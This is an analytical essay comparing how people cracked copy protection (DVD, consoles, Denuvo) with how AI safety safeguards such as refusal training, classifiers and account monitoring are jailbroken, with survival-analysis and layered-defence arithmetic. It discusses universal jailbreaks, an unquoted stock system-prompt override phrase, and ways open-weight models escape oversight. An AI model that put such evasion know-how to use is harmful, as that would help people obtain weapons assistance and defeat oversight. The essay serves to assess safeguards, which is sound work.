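# What the cracking of copy protection and content filters says about safeguards on dangerous AI capabilities

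## The two kinds of safeguard and the argument that links them

Companies that sell digital products often build in technical limits on what people can do with them, such as preventing a film service's subscribers from keeping copies or making a chatbot refuse to write pornography. Users have defeated such limits since the early years of home computing, sometimes within days of a release. Developers of the most capable AI systems now also use technical limits to keep people from getting help with mass-casualty weapons or serious cyberattacks. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, 2025) noted that three leading developers had recently put enhanced safeguards on their new models. Some security researchers expect people to defeat these newer limits too. Whether they are right depends on how similar the two kinds of limit are.

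### How the controls work

Digital rights management (DRM) limits how buyers can copy or use digital content. Anderson's *Copyright and DRM* (2020), a chapter of a textbook on security engineering, describes the basic design. The seller encrypts the file, so that a copy is useless without the key, and separately issues a licence. The licence contains the key, itself encrypted with a key unique to that customer, and a statement of what the customer may do. When someone watches Netflix in a web browser, software on the computer decrypts the film and shows it without letting the viewer save it. The weak point is that the film and the means of unlocking it both have to reach a machine the viewer owns. A crack defeats copy protection in a way that other people can use. Anderson recalls that hobbyists used to make cracks for sport and competed to put unprotected versions of new programs online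 as soon as possible after launch.

A content filter compares text, images or web addresses with a list of rules or a set of learned patterns and blocks whatever matches, as when an image generator returns an error message instead of a nude image. An age check decides which users get a stricter filter. Panzer (2026), in *OpenAI Rolls Out Age Prediction for ChatGPT Users*, reported that OpenAI had begun estimating whether a ChatGPT account belongs to someone under 18. Users who give their age as under 18 automatically get extra limits on sensitive content.

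Chatbots also have a control with no real counterpart in copy protection. A language model first learns to predict text from an enormous body of writing, dangerous facts included. Its developer then trains it further on examples of requests it should turn down, a step that engineers call safety fine-tuning. Claude, the model family of the developer Anthropic, refuses questions about producing biological or chemical weapons because the company trained it to, as Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) explains. The knowledge stays in the model, and the training changes only how readily it comes out. A jailbreak is a way of getting an AI system to do what its safeguards should block. (Owners of phones and consoles use the same word for running unapproved software on them.)

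Refusal training alone lets too much through, so some developers add a classifier, a separate, smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks those it judges harmful. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a simple case. When a user asks Fable 5 for help with virology research, the classifier flags the request and the system passes it to Opus 5, a model that is less skilled in biology and so would be less useful to a weapon-maker. Fable 5 should still answer a question about the user's own blood test.

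Account monitoring is slower and covers a customer's conduct over time. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a document on how the company meets its legal duties, lists automated detection, human review and investigations among the tools the company uses after it launches a model. A reviewer might notice, for example, that one account has requested a procedure in twenty innocent-looking pieces over a week, when the classifier would have blocked a request for the whole procedure. The company can then close the account.

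Classifiers and monitoring work only while the developer controls the machine that runs the model. A hosted model, such as ChatGPT, runs on its developer's servers, where staff can watch how people use it and change the safeguards. An open-weight model, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, is one whose parameters, the numbers set by training, anyone can download, run and alter. Whoever downloads such a model can leave out the classifier and train the refusals away, with nobody watching. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on his work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, Xander Davies (2025) reported far less progress in protecting models once attackers can manipulate the parameters. IISD, a policy institute, says in its summary of the 2026 edition of Bengio's report that misuse of open-weight models is also harder to trace.

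Bengio found that the best open-weight models trailed the leading closed ones by less than a year in November 2025. That lag limits how long a safeguard on a hosted model can keep a capability scarce, unless the makers of open-weight models also withhold it.

### Low stakes and high stakes

The same technology can serve trivial or serious ends, so it is more useful to classify safeguards by the harm their failure would cause. A low-stakes content control is a technical limit whose failure leads to financial loss, embarrassment or exposure to unwanted content. Examples include copy protection and filters on sexual text. A high-stakes safeguard is a measure meant to stop an AI system from helping with mass-casualty weapons or serious cyberattacks.

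Developers have set numerical thresholds for the upper category, though these vary. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) counts a harm as "severe" if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it does economic damage running to hundreds of billions of dollars. The company's later governance framework, written to satisfy Californian and European law, includes risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. Both thresholds are far above what a cracked video game costs its publisher. Harms in the lower category can still be serious. Families have sued OpenAI over psychological harm to ChatGPT users, and a failed age check may leave a vulnerable child unprotected.

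One AI product often carries both kinds of safeguard. ChatGPT, for example, has both age prediction and the protections that OpenAI requires for dangerous biological and cyber capabilities. Anthropic explicitly separates the two kinds. When it put stronger protections on its Claude Opus 4 model in May 2025, it wrote that they covered only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They were not meant to stop users from extracting a single, commonly available fact, such as the formula of a well-known nerve agent. In 2026 Anthropic added that it does not try to stop users from making Claude reveal its system prompt (the instructions a developer gives a model before the conversation starts), which Anthropic publishes anyway.

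News that someone has "jailbroken" a model is therefore ambiguous. Davies described the usual sequence, in which a developer's report makes a new model look robust and people soon post toxic output from it on social media. Both the report and the posts can be accurate, because the developer focused on a narrow class of requests and the people posting tried others.

### The argument and the predictions inside it

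The case for expecting high-stakes safeguards to fail like the older controls has two premises and a conclusion:

1. People have broken the popular technical controls on digital content, usually fast.
2. The safeguards on dangerous AI capabilities are controls of the same kind.
3. So people will break those safeguards too, and fast.

Much history supports premise 1, but "usually" and "fast" need to be backed by data. Denuvo, a protection system for PC games, has kept some of them uncracked for months. Stories about cracks also leave out the controls that nobody has broken yet. Statisticians call these cases censored observations because the record ends before any failure, so only a minimum lifetime is known. Averaging only the broken cases makes controls look weaker than they are.

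The argument depends mostly on premise 2. Anderson gives one reason to accept it by comparing copyright enforcement with censorship. Both keep information from certain people, either because they have not paid for it or because the authorities do not trust them with it, and a filter built to enforce copyright can often be used to censor. A weapons safeguard on a chatbot is a censorship tool in this sense, and it faces the problem censors have long faced, which is that the information exists and somebody wants it.

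Anderson's history also gives a reason for doubt. Sellers of mass-market software largely gave up on technical protection, but only partly because crackers were skilled. Protection also annoyed honest customers by interfering with backups, and some copying was good for business, since people who liked a pirated program often bought it later. Some of the low-stakes record therefore concerns controls that their owners had decided were not worth defending. Anthropic made the opposite choice with Fable 5. It launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked, knowing that this would frustrate legitimate users, because it judged that misuse could be catastrophic. In August 2026 it narrowed the block, which cut biology-related diversions to the weaker model by about 85% in its tests, but it kept professional virology and toxicology blocked.

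The conclusion, for its part, bundles together several predictions, and evidence for one of them may do nothing for another.

The least contested question is whether a safeguard will fail at all. Davies said that his team had jailbroken every model it had tested, and Anthropic wrote in January 2026 that no AI system on the market had perfectly robust defences. But failures differ in scope. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one specific behaviour and little else, while a universal jailbreak is a single technique that unlocks a whole class of harmful requests, reliably enough to help someone through a long task. Designing a weapon takes many answers, so a safeguard can still largely serve its purpose even if narrow jailbreaks get past it every week.

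How soon a safeguard will fail is harder to say, partly because time-to-crack, the time from a control's release to its first working defeat, can be measured in calendar time or in hours of attackers' work. If a thousand players each spend ten hours on a new game's protection over one weekend, the protection has lasted two days but taken 10,000 hours of work to break. Five specialists working full time would need about a year to put in the same hours. Results from red-teaming (authorised attempts to break a safeguard in order to measure or improve it) are usually given in hours of work, while stories about cracked games give calendar days. Comparing the two without converting them doesn't show which control is stronger.

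Copy protection fails largely because the customer holds the protected product and can take it apart at leisure. Much the same is true of an open-weight model, but someone attacking a hosted model can only send it messages and read the replies. Anderson observes that moving software to the cloud made the issue of copy protection go away, since the customer no longer has a program to copy. Hosting helps AI developers less, because a would-be weapon-maker wants the model's answers rather than a copy of the model, and a hosted model exists to send out answers.

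Finally, the two kinds of safeguard differ in the consequences of failure. A crack gives its user the whole game, as good as a bought copy. The consequences of a jailbreak depend on uplift, meaning how much the tool adds to what a person could already do by other means. If a search engine would have supplied the same paragraph, the failure changes little. If the model supplies expertise that the person could not have found elsewhere, one failure might do more harm than every cracked game on record. The speed with which people break copy protection is not evidence of how much uplift a jailbreak provides.

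### Two views of an imperfect safeguard

*Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (Williams-King, Le and colleagues, 2025) argues that safety training has become the latest round of computer security's cat-and-mouse game. Its closest parallel is memory errors. In older programming languages such as C, a program's data and the information that controls the program sit in the same memory. An attacker who can write past the space meant for data may take control of the whole system. Decades of defensive research have not ended these attacks, and memory errors still make up about 70% of reported vulnerabilities. The lasting fixes are to use a language that rules the error out or to prove the code correct, at great expense. A chatbot has a similar flaw because the developer's instructions and the user's message reach the model as one run of text, with no strict boundary between them.

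Their second complaint is that a new jailbreak takes so little effort that bloggers maintain lists of working ones, while a new defence takes research and retraining and often fails against the next kind of attack. They say one stock phrase could override the system prompt on OpenAI's leading models for 22 months, from September 2022 to July 2024. They add that developers start safety training only after a model has learned nearly everything else, so there will always be more possible inputs than the training has covered. They predict that attackers will keep winning until developers adopt "more principled" defences, ideally ones with mathematical guarantees.

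The forecast is conditional and concerns fine-tuning. The paper appeared some months before Anthropic put classifiers around Claude Opus 4, and it does not examine account monitoring. Its example jailbreaks are also mild: a bot that draws a horse on command, an assistant that discloses its system prompt, and advice on cutting down a stop sign. They are good evidence that users can get around refusal training, but weaker evidence about a layered system built to block one narrow class of request.

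The programmer Simon Willison put the sceptical standard more bluntly in May 2025: "In application security, 99% is a failing grade." He was writing about prompt injection, in which hidden text in a web page or email hijacks an AI system that reads it, but the arithmetic applies wherever attackers can keep trying. If a safeguard stops 99% of independent attempts, an attacker who tries a hundred times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

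People who defend imperfect safeguards reply that repeated attempts can require effort and carry risk. *Securing AI Through Defense in Depth*, from the US policy group ARI, assumes that vulnerabilities will always exist and treats security as making an attack so difficult, expensive or risky that most adversaries give up or fail. Suppose that each failed attempt in Willison's example carries a 10% chance that the company notices and bans the attacker for good. The attacker's chance of eventually succeeding then falls from near certainty to about 9%. An attacker who can open new accounts at will, or practise on a similar model elsewhere, regains much of the lost advantage, so the benefit depends on how well the monitoring works and how hard it is for a banned attacker to return.

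ARI makes a similar calculation for layered defences. Five defences that each stop 90% of attacks would together let through 0.001% if their failures were independent. But a disguise that fools one classifier may well fool the next, and if all five defences had exactly the same blind spots, 10% of attacks would get through. Real systems presumably fall somewhere between these two figures, but the calculation doesn't show where.

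Anthropic also argues that safeguards on its own products can work by making misuse harder rather than impossible. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says the aim is to make models "harder to use for catastrophic harm". *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (June 2026) concedes that someone will probably find a universal jailbreak eventually. The company planned to make jailbreaks either narrow or very expensive to produce and to shut down successful ones quickly, and it began keeping Fable customers' data for 30 days to help with that. Anthropic was defending a product it had just been forced to withdraw, and a policy of tolerating some failures suits a company that sells access. But its reasoning is the same as ARI's and has to be judged on the numbers.

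The two views are closer than they sound. Bengio co-wrote the cat-and-mouse paper and chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, which describes layered safeguards as strengthening protection against misuse. Williams-King and colleagues also draw a lesson from computer security, that a defender who faces easy attacks must rebalance the effort required of each side, usually by investing heavily up front. Anthropic and ARI would say that classifiers and monitoring are meant to do this. The remaining disagreement is largely factual, about how difficult those layers have made a useful attack and for which attackers.

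## How long copy protection has lasted

The argument for expecting AI safeguards to fail assumes that people have broken older controls, usually quickly. Hobbyists, reporters and one economist have recorded enough dates to test this assumption. People eventually cracked nearly every well-known system, but the time this took, always given here in calendar time, ranged from one hour to more than twelve years.

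### Discs, consoles and phones

Michael Steil's *Playstation 3 Hacking* (2010) lists thirteen locked devices and, for nearly all of them, how long it took someone to run unapproved software. Steil showed the first version of the list in 2007 at the Chaos Communication Congress, a hackers' conference, to argue that people eventually break the restrictions on every popular device whose maker limits what software it can run. In *Console Hacking 2010*, presented at the same conference, bushing, marcan and colleagues (2010) reused the list and amended one entry.

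Most of the table below comes from Steil. The Xbox One figure comes from Nasir's *12 years after release, the Xbox One has finally been hacked*. The figures for Denuvo, which protects PC games, come from Tom's Hardware's *A brief history of Denuvo DRM and the new hypervisor bypass*. The dates for the disc formats are public record.

| System | Released | Time to first working defeat | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
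| DVD encryption | 1996 | about 3 years (October 1999) | public record |
| d-box 2 (pay-TV receiver) | 2000 | 3 months | Steil |
| Xbox | 2001 | 4 months | Steil |
| GameCube | 2001 | 12 months | Steil |
| iPod | 2001 | under 12 months | Steil |
| Nintendo DS | 2004 | 6 months | Steil |
| PlayStation Portable (PSP) | 2004 | 2 months | Steil |
| Xbox 360 | 2005 | 12 months | Steil |
| HD DVD | 2006 | about 9 months (December 2006) | public record |
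| Blu-ray | 2006 | about 7 months (January 2007) | public record |
| Wii | 2006 | 1 month | Steil |
| PlayStation 3 | 2006 | 4 years from launch, or 12 months from the loss of Linux | Steil; bushing and colleagues |
| Apple TV | 2007 | 2 weeks | Steil |
| iPhone | 2007 | 1 month, later given as 11 days | Steil |
| iPad | 2010 | 1 day | Steil |
| Xbox One | 2013 | over 12 years (2026) | Nasir |
| Denuvo, first version | 2014 | about 1 month | Tom's Hardware |
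| Denuvo, in *Resident Evil Requiem* | 2026 | 1 hour | Tom's Hardware |

Eleven of Steil's devices have a definite figure for how long their protection lasted, and the median is three months. "Usually fast" is therefore a fair description of how consumer electronics of the 2000s were cracked. The individual figures are less exact than they look, because someone had to decide when the period began and what counted as a defeat.

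The PlayStation 3's copy protection lasted either four years or twelve months, depending on the starting point. Steil counted from the console's launch. Bushing and colleagues preferred to count from when Sony stopped letting owners install Linux, because hobbyists had little reason to attack the console while they could still install it.

Steil's twelve-month figure for the Xbox 360 measures the time to the first break that let people run their own software. Commenters under his post pointed out that somebody had already modified the console's disc drive in 2006 to play copied games. Steil left that out because it didn't help people who wanted to write software, but a publisher worried about piracy would have counted it. Another reader complained that the list mixed permanent defeats with ones the manufacturer could fix in an update.

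The date on which disc encryption was broken is similarly ambiguous. The first program to decrypt HD DVDs, in December 2006, needed a separate key for each film. Two months later a hobbyist published a single key that worked for every HD DVD and Blu-ray disc then on sale. Which date to compare with a jailbreak of an AI system depends on whether the jailbreak is narrow, like the key to one film, or universal, like the key to all of them.

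Steil saw "a pretty clear correlation" between the quality of a device's security and how long it lasted, but he had to make exceptions for the PlayStation 3 and the GameCube. The GameCube lasted a year with rather weak security because hackers were busy with the more powerful Xbox. The correlation is weak evidence because it rests on so few devices and Steil explained the exceptions after the fact. The GameCube is more useful as a warning that protection may last a long time only because nobody is trying very hard to break it.

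He also noticed that newer devices seemed to be cracked faster, and suggested that more people had taken up the hobby. The iPad, which was cracked in a day in 2010, fitted the trend, but the next Xbox did not.

### The long life of the Xbox One

Microsoft launched the Xbox One in November 2013. According to TechSpot, a separate security processor checked each stage of the console's start-up and blocked anything without a valid cryptographic signature. The designers also tried to remove every type of weakness that hackers had used against the Xbox 360. Years after release, Xbox engineers still called the console "the most secure product Microsoft has ever produced".

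A partial break came first, in July 2024. In *Xbox Series X New Kernel Exploit Collateral Damage Released Online*, De Meo described a flaw in the software of the Xbox One and its successors that gave users full control of the compartment where apps run. Games run elsewhere, so the flaw did not allow piracy. Users could already get much the same control by switching on Microsoft's developer mode.

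The deeper break came in early 2026, when Markus Gaasedelen, a security researcher, showed at the RE//verse conference that he could make the Xbox One's main chip skip its own checks by disturbing its power supply during start-up. He first had to build measuring equipment because he couldn't see what was happening inside the chip. The attack gives control of the whole machine, including the security processor, and Microsoft can't fix the flaw with an update because the vulnerable code is part of the silicon. Schneier (2026), in *Microsoft Xbox One Hacked*, called it "an impressive feat".

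Few people can repeat the hack. Nasir reported that it works only on the original Xbox One, not on the later One S and One X, and that it requires removing components from the circuit board. Developers may eventually package it in an add-on chip that does the difficult part automatically. Until then, it is debatable whether the Xbox One counts as cracked. If a crack has to be something other people can use, the console's protection is still unbroken.

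It took more than twelve years for anyone to publicly defeat the Xbox One's hardware protection, even though owners had the console at home, with no time limit and nobody watching. Copy protection therefore doesn't always fail quickly once customers have the product. Microsoft had moved on to newer consoles by the time the protection was defeated, so it had lasted for as long as it had much commercial value, although Steil's prediction did come true in the end.

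### Denuvo's changing fortunes

Denuvo Anti-Tamper is a better test than any single console, because the same company has been defending one product against the same cracking community since 2014. The Austrian firm Denuvo, a subsidiary of the security company Irdeto, sells the software to publishers of PC games. The software scrambles parts of a game's code, ties each copy to a particular computer's hardware and periodically contacts Denuvo's servers. Much of the earlier protection only checked that the right CD was in the drive, and someone with middling skills could defeat that in an afternoon, according to Tom's Hardware.

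Crackers took about a month to defeat Denuvo's first version, an almost unheard-of delay. An upgraded version lasted about a year and a half, and the leading crackers nearly gave up. But in 2017, unprotected copies again began appearing on the day of release.

Denuvo held up for most of the eight years after 2017, when it might have seemed finished. Around 2018 the company added another layer of obfuscation (code written so that outsiders cannot follow it), and cracking a single game again took weeks or even months. Crackers fully defeated it in 2019, but further updates put them behind again. From 2020 to 2025 apparently only two people were working on cracking it, first one known as Empress and later one known as voices38. Most protected games remained uncracked throughout that period, and those that were cracked had usually been on sale for some time.

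The change came from a new kind of attack that uses a hypervisor, a program that runs underneath the operating system, to intercept Denuvo's checks. A collective called MKDev published a demonstration in December 2025, and other groups built on it within weeks. A copy of *Resident Evil Requiem* was circulating one hour after the game's release, and a copy of *Crimson Desert* followed on that game's release day.

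Tom's Hardware calls these releases bypasses rather than cracks. A crack removes or disables the protection in the game's code, while a bypass leaves the game mostly unchanged and adds something outside it. To use these bypasses, players must switch off much of Windows's security and trust an anonymous group with access to the deepest level of the computer. Some well-known distributors of pirated games refused to carry bypasses until the groups had dropped the most drastic of these requirements. The one-hour figure is real, but it refers to a bypass that a cautious player might decline to use.

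Voices38 kept producing traditional cracks, and did so faster. PlayGround.ru's *voices38 взломал уже 33 игры с Denuvo менее чем за год* reported a tally by the distributor FitGirl for 14 October 2025 to 4 August 2026, which gave 33 games and an average cracking time of nine to ten days. That average is almost certainly the gap between one crack and the next, since the period covers 294 days and 294 divided by 33 is about nine. It doesn't measure how long each game had been on sale before it was cracked.

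In early September 2026, voices38 released five cracks in one day after a 21-day pause (Sobiraj, 2026, *Voices38 brachte fünf Denuvo-Cracks auf einen Streich*). Denuvo sued voices38 that month. The complaint names 26 games, including both 2026 releases and sports titles as old as *FIFA 20* (Van der Sar, *Denuvo Sues Game Cracker 'voices38' for Bypassing its Anti-Tamper DRM*). A good part of the summer's output was therefore a backlog of older games.

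The backlog helps to separate calendar time from effort. If voices38 is one person who finishes a game every nine days, then a game that stayed protected for three years may have taken only nine days of work, after three years in which nobody attempted it. (Building the tools took longer, and no one outside knows how long.) Denuvo's record from 2020 to 2025 is less impressive when measured in hours of attackers' work than in years, because so few attackers were working on it. Tom's Hardware points out that the job requires skill, stubbornness and free time together, and that people with all three rarely work for nothing. Denuvo achieved a good deal by making cracking hard enough to drive nearly everyone away, but a few determined newcomers could undo that.

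In late September 2026, Nasir (2026), in *Piracy group behind hypervisor-based Denuvo bypasses disbands following Denuvo's lawsuit against voices38*, reported that the group behind the bypasses had shut down, with a member citing legal action as a concern. Its published method remains available to others. Voices38 released more cracks in October, according to Frank (2026), in *Denuvo gegen Voices38*, and was still anonymous and active at the end of November, according to Sobiraj (2026), in *Denuvo versus voices38*. Denuvo had promised in the spring to strengthen its product without reaching deeper into players' computers. Kirigiri, one of the bypass makers, argued that such a product could never reliably detect a hypervisor, because the hypervisor runs below Windows while Denuvo runs on Windows as an ordinary program.

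Over twelve years, the time Denuvo's protection lasted rose from a month to well over a year, fell to hours, rose to years for most titles, and then fell back to an hour for some. No single number describes this history, and the direction of the latest change has never reliably predicted the next one.

### What a few weeks of protection are worth

Publishers keep paying for a product with this record because they need it to work only for a limited time. The economist William Volckmann, of the University of North Carolina, estimated how long they need it in "The Revenue Effects of Denuvo Digital Rights Management on PC Video Games", published in the journal *Entertainment Computing*. He examined 86 Denuvo-protected games released on Steam, the online PC games shop, between September 2014 and the end of 2022.

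Most publishers keep their sales figures secret, so Volckmann had to infer them. KitGuru's *Study shows Denuvo is only effective up to 12 weeks after release* explains that he combined counts of new user reviews on Steam with average active player counts, using the player counts only for single-player games. People with pirated copies are generally not included in either count. The method can show whether sales dropped faster than usual once a crack was available, but not a game's income in dollars.

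They did. A crack cost a game around 19% of its revenue in each week that followed. The effect on the total depended on when the crack arrived, and WN Hub's *Cracking Denuvo protection in the release week results in a 20% drop* (2024) gives the main results:

| When the crack appears | Loss of total revenue |
|---|---|
| Release week | about 20% |
| Six weeks after release | about 5% |
| Twelve weeks after release | close to zero |

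The weekly and total figures are consistent because a crack can only reduce revenue that a game has yet to earn. In the first week, that is nearly all of the game's revenue, and a crack removes about a fifth of it. If a crack in the sixth week also removes about a fifth of the remaining revenue, and that loss equals 5% of the total, then only about a quarter of the revenue was still to come. After twelve weeks, almost no revenue remains for a crack to reduce.

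Averages across all the games are a little lower than the headline figure. heise online's *Copy protection for games does not have to last long* gives a mean loss of 15% and a median of 20% over the first twelve weeks.

Volckmann could draw these conclusions only if cracks arrived more or less at random. If crackers had targeted the biggest hits first, comparing games cracked early with games cracked late would have mixed the effect of piracy with the effect of being a hit, since hits may lose their audience faster or more slowly than other games. So he checked whether anything about a game predicted how soon it would be cracked. According to TechSpot, popularity, price, genre and gameplay made no apparent difference. Tom's Hardware's *Publishers face 20% game revenue reduction if Denuvo DRM is cracked quickly* quotes his conclusion that "the characteristics of a game cannot explain its likelihood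 of being cracked", and adds the condition that cracking groups were interested in the game.

Publishers pay for Denuvo mainly on games they expect to sell, so the 86 titles Volckmann compared were mostly ones expected to be popular. Among those games, he could not tell which would be cracked first. This doesn't show that crackers are indifferent to what they crack, and 86 games may be too few to reveal a modest preference.

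The figures also rely on reviews, which track sales only if roughly the same share of buyers writes one each week. And the data end in 2022, before the hypervisor bypasses, so they can't show how much those bypasses affect sales. A bypass that appears on release day but requires players to lower their computer's defences might cost a publisher less than the 20% that Volckmann found for early cracks, or more if enough players don't mind.

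Still, the study gives the clearest measure of success for copy protection, which is whether it lasts the twelve weeks or so that a publisher needs. According to KitGuru's account of the study, Denuvo usually lasted that long. Volckmann saw little reason to keep the protection on a game after three months, since it annoys customers and can cause technical problems. By this measure, Denuvo mostly worked between 2014 and 2022, even on many games that crackers eventually broke.

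High-stakes safeguards still matter after the twelfth week, because help with a biological weapon is as dangerous a year after a model's launch as on the first day, at least until people can get the same help elsewhere. The nearest equivalent to a game's sales window is the lag before open-weight models catch up, which Bengio put at under a year. A safeguard that lasted as long as Denuvo usually has would cover only part of that lag.

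### The games that nobody has cracked

The uncracked games are the censored observations in Denuvo's record. Either a game's protection is still intact when someone compiles the list, or its publisher withdraws the protection before anyone cracks it, in which case nobody will ever find out how long it would have lasted. The makers of *Doom Eternal* and *Devil May Cry 5* withdrew theirs on or around release day.

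Steil's own list shows how much leaving out such cases can matter. In 2007 it had nine devices with a definite lifetime, averaging 4.6 months, and one marked "not yet", the PlayStation 3. When the PlayStation 3 was cracked after four years, the average for the same list rose to nearly nine months. The earlier average was too low because it left out the device that lasted longest.

Waiting for every system to be cracked is rarely practical, so statisticians use a method that Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published in 1958, originally for data such as the survival times of patients. It includes each case for as long as it was observed and does not require a guess about what happened afterwards.

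In an invented example, crackers defeat four of ten protected games, at weeks 1, 3, 8 and 20. The other six are still uncracked when last checked, two at week 5, one at week 12 and three at week 30. The four cracked games lasted (1 + 3 + 8 + 20) ÷ 4 = 8 weeks on average, and a news story about them might well report that the protection lasts about two months.

For each week in which a crack occurred, the Kaplan-Meier method calculates what share of the games at risk, meaning those still protected and under observation, stayed protected. If *n* games are at risk in a given week and *d* of them are cracked, this share is 1 − *d*/*n*. The estimated chance of surviving to any date is the product of these shares up to that date.

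| Week of crack | Games at risk | Share that gets through | Estimated survival so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 9/10 | 90% |
| 3 | 9 | 8/9 | 80% |
| 8 | 6 | 5/6 | 67% |
| 20 | 4 | 3/4 | 50% |

The number of games at risk drops from nine in week 3 to six in week 8 because one game was cracked in week 3 and the records for two others end in week 5, when they were still uncracked. Those two count as survivors through week 5 and are left out of the calculation after that. The game last seen uncracked in week 12 is also left out after that week, before the final crack.

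On this estimate, half of all games survive to week 20, which is two and a half times the average survival time of the cracked games. The gap is just as large in the share of games whose protection lasts beyond the eighth week, which is what a publisher would want to know. That share is 25% among the cracked games (one of four), compared with a Kaplan-Meier estimate of 67% for all games.

Two other shortcuts also give wrong answers. Treating the six intact games as cracked on the day they were last seen gives an average of 14.4 weeks, which must be too low because all six lasted past that day. Counting six uncracked games out of ten gives a survival rate of 60%, which is too high because it assumes that the two games last seen at week 5 are still uncracked months later.

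Even with the better method, the estimate is imprecise because it is based on only ten games. By a standard formula for the margin of error, the survival rate at week 20 could be anywhere between about 13% and 87%. The estimate also stops at week 30, when the record ends. Testers who attack an AI safeguard for a fixed number of hours and fail have the same kind of data. They know the safeguard withstood that many hours of work, but not whether it would have withstood another hour.

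The estimate also assumes that games which leave the record early would have been cracked at the same rate as those that stay in it, which may not hold for real data. If publishers withdraw Denuvo mainly from older games that crackers have lost interest in, the remaining games are more tempting targets, and the estimate will understate the protection's strength. If they withdraw it because they have heard that a crack is coming, the estimate will overstate it.

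The more serious assumption is that a game's risk of being cracked depends on its age, not on the date. That assumption failed for Denuvo in early 2026, when a single new method threatened old and new games alike. A survival curve drawn from the games of 2020 to 2025, with every uncracked title counted, would have given *Resident Evil Requiem* a very good chance of reaching its twelfth week uncracked. The assumption may also have failed, to a lesser degree, for the iPad, since hobbyists had already practised for three years on the iPhone, which ran closely related software.

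## How protection is broken, how the break spreads and whether it can be repaired

The 2026 bypasses threatened both old and new Denuvo games because they all relied on the same kind of check, which ran on a computer the player controlled. Many older breaks had the same causes, or came from a key that too many copies shared. How much AI safeguards share these weaknesses depends mostly on who holds the model.

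### Where copy protection gives way

Like other copy protection, DVD encryption was vulnerable because every player in a viewer's home held the means of decryption. According to *Copyright and DRM*, the format's designers added the encryption at the last minute to satisfy Hollywood and limited the key to 40 bits to comply with American export rules. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, but design mistakes left an attacker with only about 65,000 to try. Jon Lech Johansen, a Norwegian teenager, worked out the algorithm and wrote a decryption program, DeCSS. A longer key would have stopped people from guessing it, but not from taking a working key out of a player. Companies that wrote player software for PCs had to obfuscate their code, which made the key harder to find but left it on the viewer's computer.

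The code that checks whether a copy is legitimate runs on the buyer's computer. The Denuvo bypasses leave that code unchanged but give it false information. HotHardware explains that when Denuvo queries the machine, the hypervisor returns the answers needed to pass the check. Denuvo could look for odd processor identifiers or measure response times, but it would still be doing so on the compromised machine. HotHardware also relays a report that some games may soon have to contact a server every 14 days. That would move part of the check to a computer the player doesn't control, but it would also lock out legitimate customers who are offline for too long.

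The copy protection on HD DVD and Blu-ray failed because the discs shared a key. The one that a hobbyist published in early 2007 unlocked every disc then on sale. Pay-television companies had a similar problem. Anderson tells of someone who bought a second-hand PC, looked through its hard disk out of curiosity and recovered one operator's entire subscriber management system, including the master keys. Enthusiasts used it to write software that imitated a subscriber's card but ignored the operator's order to switch off.

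### How one expert serves everyone

Four Microsoft employees set out the general argument in 2002. Biddle, England and colleagues, in *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*, used "darknet" for all the ways people share digital content, from file-sharing networks to discs copied for friends. (The word now more often means hidden websites.) They made three assumptions:

1. Some users will get any widely distributed item in a form that they can copy.
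2. Users will copy an item if they can and if it interests them.
3. Fast connections link users to one another.

Under the first assumption, at least one unprotected copy gets into circulation, and under the other two, it reaches everyone who wants it. Most of those people need no skill, because they receive the film or game with the protection already removed. A protection system therefore has to withstand its most capable attacker, even if the average customer could never break it.

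Suppose, for illustration, that five million people buy a game and each has a one-in-a-million chance of being both able and willing to crack it. The expected number of crackers is five, and the chance of having none is about 0.7%. Without a network to share copies, only those five people would have free copies, and the publisher would hardly notice. But if everyone with a free copy gives it to one new person each day, the number of copies doubles daily, and one cracked copy becomes about a million in 20 days.

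If the protection were ten times harder to crack, so that only one buyer in ten million could do it, the expected number of crackers would fall to 0.5 and the chance that nobody succeeds would rise to about 61%. The first assumption therefore amounts to a claim that capable attackers are never that scarce. That claim held for DVDs. It nearly failed for Denuvo between 2020 and 2025, when only two people seem to have been cracking it, and it did fail for the Xbox One for twelve years.

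Biddle and colleagues called a system "break once, break everywhere" if what someone learns by defeating one copy works on all the others, which makes a single break so damaging. They thought most commercial DRM had this weakness, and the DVD was their model case. They also saw that the speed of sharing mattered as much as the strength of the protection. Even sophisticated DRM would be useless if copies reached everyone instantly, but even a weak system would work well if people shared only within small, isolated groups, because each group would need its own expert to break the protection.

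The paper covers goods sold to thousands or millions of practically anonymous buyers, and it explicitly excludes military, industrial and personal secrets. Legal scholar Wendy Seltzer pointed out in *Infrastructures of Censorship and Lessons from Copyright Resistance* that the argument starts from content of mass interest, such as a new film, which many people will work to decrypt and pass on. She doubted that unpopular political writing would attract enough people for this. Few people want instructions for a weapon either, although a single reader may be enough to do harm.

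### What happens when the owner tries to suppress a leak

Hollywood's lawyers obtained injunctions against people who had put DeCSS online. Many people saw this as censorship, and the code soon spread further, to foreign websites, T-shirts and songs. The Norwegian authorities prosecuted Johansen, but the courts acquitted him in 2003.

The disc industry had the same experience four years later. In spring 2007 the consortium behind the encryption of HD DVD and Blu-ray sent legal demands to websites that had published the key, a string of 32 characters. On 1 May, Digg users posted the string so many times that the link-sharing site's managers gave up deleting it. Seltzer found this typical of attempts to suppress keys and decryption code, which have often led to "even more gleeful, widespread distribution".

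But legal pressure worked better against things that were harder to move than a short string. Early music-sharing sites closed soon after copyright holders wrote to the universities and companies that hosted them. Napster, a file-sharing service that relied on a central index, shrank once a court made it police that index. Later networks had no centre, and Seltzer describes a shift towards smaller groups that gave up mass reach so that they could last. A secret short enough to fit on a T-shirt is about the hardest thing to suppress, and a jailbreak that fits in a chat message is nearly as portable. A large AI model, however, can take up more than a terabyte and needs expensive hardware to run.

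### Hosted models and breaks that can expire

A darknet needs machines on which people can play what they have copied, and Biddle and colleagues assumed that everyone would own one. Users of a hosted AI model cannot run it on their own machines, because the developer keeps its parameters, also called weights. A jailbreak therefore works only on the developer's machines, though people can share the technique or the answers they have already obtained with it.

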